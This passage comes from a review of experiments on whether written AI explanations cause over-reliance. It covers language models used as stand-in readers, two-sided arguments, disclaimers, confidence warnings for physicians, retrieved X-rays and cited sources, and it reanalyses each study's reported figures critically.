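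A text about another week can also affect readers. It describes this week's prediction wrongly, so careful readers could notice the mismatch and become less confident, while others could be misled. An empty text like the chess placebo avoids this problem, but readers may see at once that it is empty. An experiment that used both kinds of text would show more than one that used only one kind.

### Reassurance about distorted inputs

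Text had its clearest effect on the distorted inputs. The researchers replaced recent consumption with values far too low for winter or far too high for summer, then regenerated the prediction, the SHAP values and the text. The models recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without text, but only 15% with it. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance, and the statistical evidence for it is strong.

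However, text did not make the models worse at telling the two kinds of prediction apart. Without text, they accepted 95% of normal predictions and 70% of distorted ones; with text, they accepted 98% and 85%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.1 in both conditions, while the bias towards accepting strengthened from −1.1 to −1.6. The text made the models more willing to call any prediction reliable, as the persuasion prediction implies. This is still harmful if the purpose of checking is to catch the rare wrong prediction.

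This experiment had no placebo, so the cause could be the text's presence or its content. The content is a plausible cause because the prompt for every text included a question about how much confidence readers can place in the forecast, along with the same accuracy figures. In a printed example about a normal week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but actual use was 33 kilowatt-hours higher than predicted. A sentence like this could reassure readers even when the inputs are unusual.

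### What stand-ins can and cannot show

Language models are cheap and can answer thousands of questions quickly, so researchers will probably use them as stand-in participants more often. They are well suited to finding faults in the texts themselves, such as a narrative that describes absurd inputs as if they made sense, because these faults don't depend on who is reading. A hospital could use language models to look for such faults before asking doctors to spend time on the system.

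The number of judgements is little guide to how other readers would respond, because Lukassen and colleagues had 60 weeks of data but only two readers, the models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The two models differed more from each other than most conditions did. In the placebo experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was right 53% of the time when it saw no text, and GPT-4o 37%. Adding more weeks would make the averages for these two models more precise but would not show how a third model would answer, let alone a person.

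Results varied even with the same two models. One condition appeared in two experiments with identical information and texts, but accuracy was 39.2% in the first and 47.9% in the second. Most of this gap arose because 38 of the 240 answers in the first experiment were counted as wrong for lacking a readable confidence rating. Excluding those answers, accuracy was 46.5%, almost the same as without text.

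Finding that narratives don't help language models is also weak evidence that they don't help people. A narrative mostly restates the SHAP values in prose, which adds little for a language model that can read the table directly. Many people can't, which is why the lay people surveyed by Martens and colleagues understood narratives better than charts. Language models standing in for people resemble the ideal decision-maker described by Guo and colleagues, who gains nothing from an explanation because it contains no new information.

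The placebo effect is even harder to study with language models in place of people. Langer argued that people often don't pay attention to the reasons they hear. A nurse may skim a paragraph at the end of a shift, or accept it because disagreeing would mean more paperwork. A language model processes every word of a short text without these pressures, so if irrelevant text raises its confidence, the cause may be quite different. Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as analogues of human behaviour, not direct evidence of it. They cite research in which language models matched people's broad judgements of explanations but were less reliable at checking numbers, which these tasks required. They also suspect that text would mislead people more than it misled the models, but they have not tested this.

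Researchers could check how well language models stand in for people by giving them tasks that people have already done. Marusich and colleagues have published their texts and their participants' answers. If the models followed the AI more often with neutral text than with the prediction alone, and no more often with propaganda, researchers could give more weight to their answers to new questions.

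## Presenting text so that readers check it

Most written explanations in these experiments argued for the AI's answer, and readers often followed that answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have also tested designs meant to make people check what they read. Some leave the text unchanged but, for example, add a heat map, have doctors answer before they see the advice, or show loan evaluators signals that may lead them to disagree. Others change the text or give readers something to compare it with. Several of these designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly among lay people, and some also made people ignore good advice.

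### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or solve the problem alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out. Many explanations don't do this. For example, checking a paragraph that justifies an AI's answer to a reading question can take as long as answering the question.

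Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its suggestions were right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path through the maze, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong. One version highlighted the path on the maze, and a written version listed the turns (e.g. "left, left, up, right").

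On the hardest mazes, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance compared with the suggestion alone. They made no clear difference on easy and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected one on the medium mazes. On both medium and hard mazes, people who read the list of turns over-relied more than those who saw highlights. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, people who read the list had about five times the odds of accepting a wrong exit, with an interval from 2 to 13 on the hard mazes.

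However, people who read the list did not over-rely noticeably more than people who saw only the suggestion. The result shows that text can fail to help when it is hard to check, but is not evidence that text persuades people. A list of turns is also very different from a narrative. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the 170 people in the written group later and compared them with the highlight group from their first experiment.

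When the researchers made the errors even more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Each participant saw three wrong suggestions, making about 45 decisions in total, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be as high as 7%. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which gives some reason to expect people to check more when a patient's health is at stake.

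It is less clear whether the principle carries over to medicine or lending. In a maze, an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when every statement in the medical narrative is true. Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages before turning to mazes, and they stopped both early because the effects did not seem large. They blame the task, since many participants could skim the passages for the answer. That is plausible, but the evidence still comes from a task chosen after another one had not worked.

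### Arguments for and against an answer

Even the neutral texts in Marusich and colleagues' experiment gave reasons only for the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested texts that give both sides. They showed 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were supposed to know enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problems.

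Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model, of which exactly four were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups saw:

- the answer alone
- the full reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering
- a summary of this reasoning
- a justification of the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- a case for the answer and a case against it, also written afterwards

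| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. Readers of the two-sided text and readers of the full reasoning both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Sensitivity (*d′*) was between 0.5 and 0.6 for both groups, compared with about 0.2 for people who saw the answer alone. The main difference between the two groups of readers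 is that those who read the full reasoning were more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

So which text is better depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same rates would make people 69% accurate with the full reasoning and 65% accurate with the two-sided text. The two-sided text would be better for an AI that is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

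These findings are uncertain because the groups were small and the main results come without significance tests. The percentages imply that people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 45 of 96 when they saw the two-sided text. Even if all the decisions were independent, the true effect could range from 21 percentage points less over-reliance to 7 points more.

A published example suggests how a text that argues both for and against an answer might help. DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that R1 had made. A reader who notices this has a reason to accept the answer, but an anxious reader may just see a list of problems.

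No experts took part in this experiment, but the participants who said they knew the answer immediately come closest. They judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 62% with the two-sided text. This comparison rests on few decisions and can't establish how experts would react, but doctors could react the same way if a language model produced objections to every correct diagnosis.

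Readers' opinions were again unreliable. They said that 83% of the justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model had written the justifications after the AI had answered.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

An easier approach is to keep the explanation and add a warning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 US crowdworkers. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

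One group received ordinary advice, consisting of an answer and an explanation. A second group received advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red or pink highlights on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

| Logic questions | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Answer withheld |
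|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

These figures leave out cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice. The disclaimer was the only change that improved both rates, and it raised *d′* from about 0.3 to 0.7. Highlighting lowered over-reliance by 18 points but also lowered the use of right advice by 14 points. The second drop was not significant (p = 0.1), but *d′* rose only to about 0.4, so highlighting mostly made people rely less on all advice, right or wrong. Withholding the answer had a similar effect, with a *d′* of about 0.5.

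The disclaimer's success is surprising, because the same sentence followed every piece of advice and so gave no hint of which advice was wrong. It could help only by making people read more critically. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from two questions and the p-value for better discrimination was 0.04 in an experiment with many comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve discrimination on the bean-counting task, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, people were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it, while always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 62%.

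Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff learn to ignore repeated false alarms. A radiologist who sees the same sentence under every report would probably stop noticing it within days.

Highlighting the words to which a language model gave a low probability may not direct readers to false statements. The model can give "large" a low probability because "big" would have fitted as well, and still give a false diagnosis a high probability. The participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the words. They took significantly longer to use the highlighted advice than ordinary advice, and they rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

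Withholding the answer was the most demanding change for participants. In the bean task, they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given ordinary advice. Many apparently skipped the calculation. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, the share who followed unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who followed helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Sensitivity stayed at about 0.3, so participants relied on the advice less but got no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

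### Warnings that differ from case to case

A warning could be more effective if it appeared mainly when the advice was doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three other language models.

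Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few randomised results among doctors that favour such a design. Training alone does not seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones.

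The abstract does not report the gain separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. Since half of the recommendations were wrong, physicians could have scored higher just by relying on all of them less. They may also have relied on the traffic light instead of checking the recommendations themselves. That could still be useful if the light is accurate, but other language models may catch errors that researchers insert more easily than mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

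### Images to compare with the patient's

Doctors can also check a diagnosis against evidence instead of an argument. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld surveyed the literature and found that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, unless the explanations help people verify the answer. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) cites their survey and presents a method in which the AI proposes a diagnosis and shows four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed show the same condition. The doctor then judges whether the patient's X-ray looks like them. If the AI wrongly proposes a collapsed lung, for instance, the four real collapsed lungs should look different from the patient's.

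The researchers tested this with 69 physicians, of whom 25 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal medicine, anaesthesia, surgery or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. They diagnosed three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with its diagnosis and a saliency map, and three with the retrieved X-rays. The AI was right about two thirds of the images.

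| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and retrieved X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Overall accuracy was about 55% with retrieved X-rays, compared with 52% with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues give the overall figure with retrieved X-rays as about 70%, but that is the accuracy for cases where the AI was right. In those cases, accuracy was 5 points higher than with the diagnosis alone, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. There was no gain when the AI was wrong, which is when a verification tool should help most. The effect of the AI being right or wrong also did not differ significantly between the displays, so the experiment gives no good evidence that retrieved X-rays help people tell right advice from wrong.

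It doesn't show that the physicians resisted wrong advice either. Without AI, they were right only 24% of the time on these X-rays, so their accuracy couldn't fall much, as in the skin-disease experiment.

When the AI was right, physicians with less than 11 years of experience were about 70% accurate with the retrieved X-rays, and those with more experience about 65%. The researchers infer that the design is most useful for less experienced doctors, but their higher accuracy doesn't show that the display helped them more. Only 24 physicians had 11 or more years of experience, and they made about 48 decisions with this display when the AI was right. Radiologists were 65% accurate with the retrieved X-rays, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with saliency maps, while other physicians did about equally well with the X-rays and the maps. The radiologists' 5-point difference between the retrieved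 X-rays and the diagnosis alone amounts to two or three decisions.

The similar photographs in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiment worked in much the same way. They made lay people follow both right and wrong advice slightly more than with the prediction alone. Examples can also look convincing, especially to someone who doesn't know which differences matter.

### Sources for a written answer

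A citation that the reader can open is the closest text equivalent to retrieved X-rays. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians used citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether each passage supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they believed that answer.

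Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Checking the sources was informative. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found none. But the same check failed in many of the cases where it mattered most:

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
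| Gave up a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 65% (15 of 23) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Once physicians thought a source supported the AI's answer, they changed their own answers nearly as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A source can support a statement that is true in general but does not fit the patient. Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend making an answer easier to check than to work out. Comparing an answer with a cited passage is easier than working out the diagnosis, but it shows only whether the passage supports the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

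Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary how well the sources supported the answers, so the pattern may arise partly because physicians who already find an answer convincing are more inclined to see support for it. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so it can't show whether the citations improved discrimination. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and an AI that was wrong. Doctors at work also don't have to rate every source before deciding, and a citation they never open may only make the answer look better supported.
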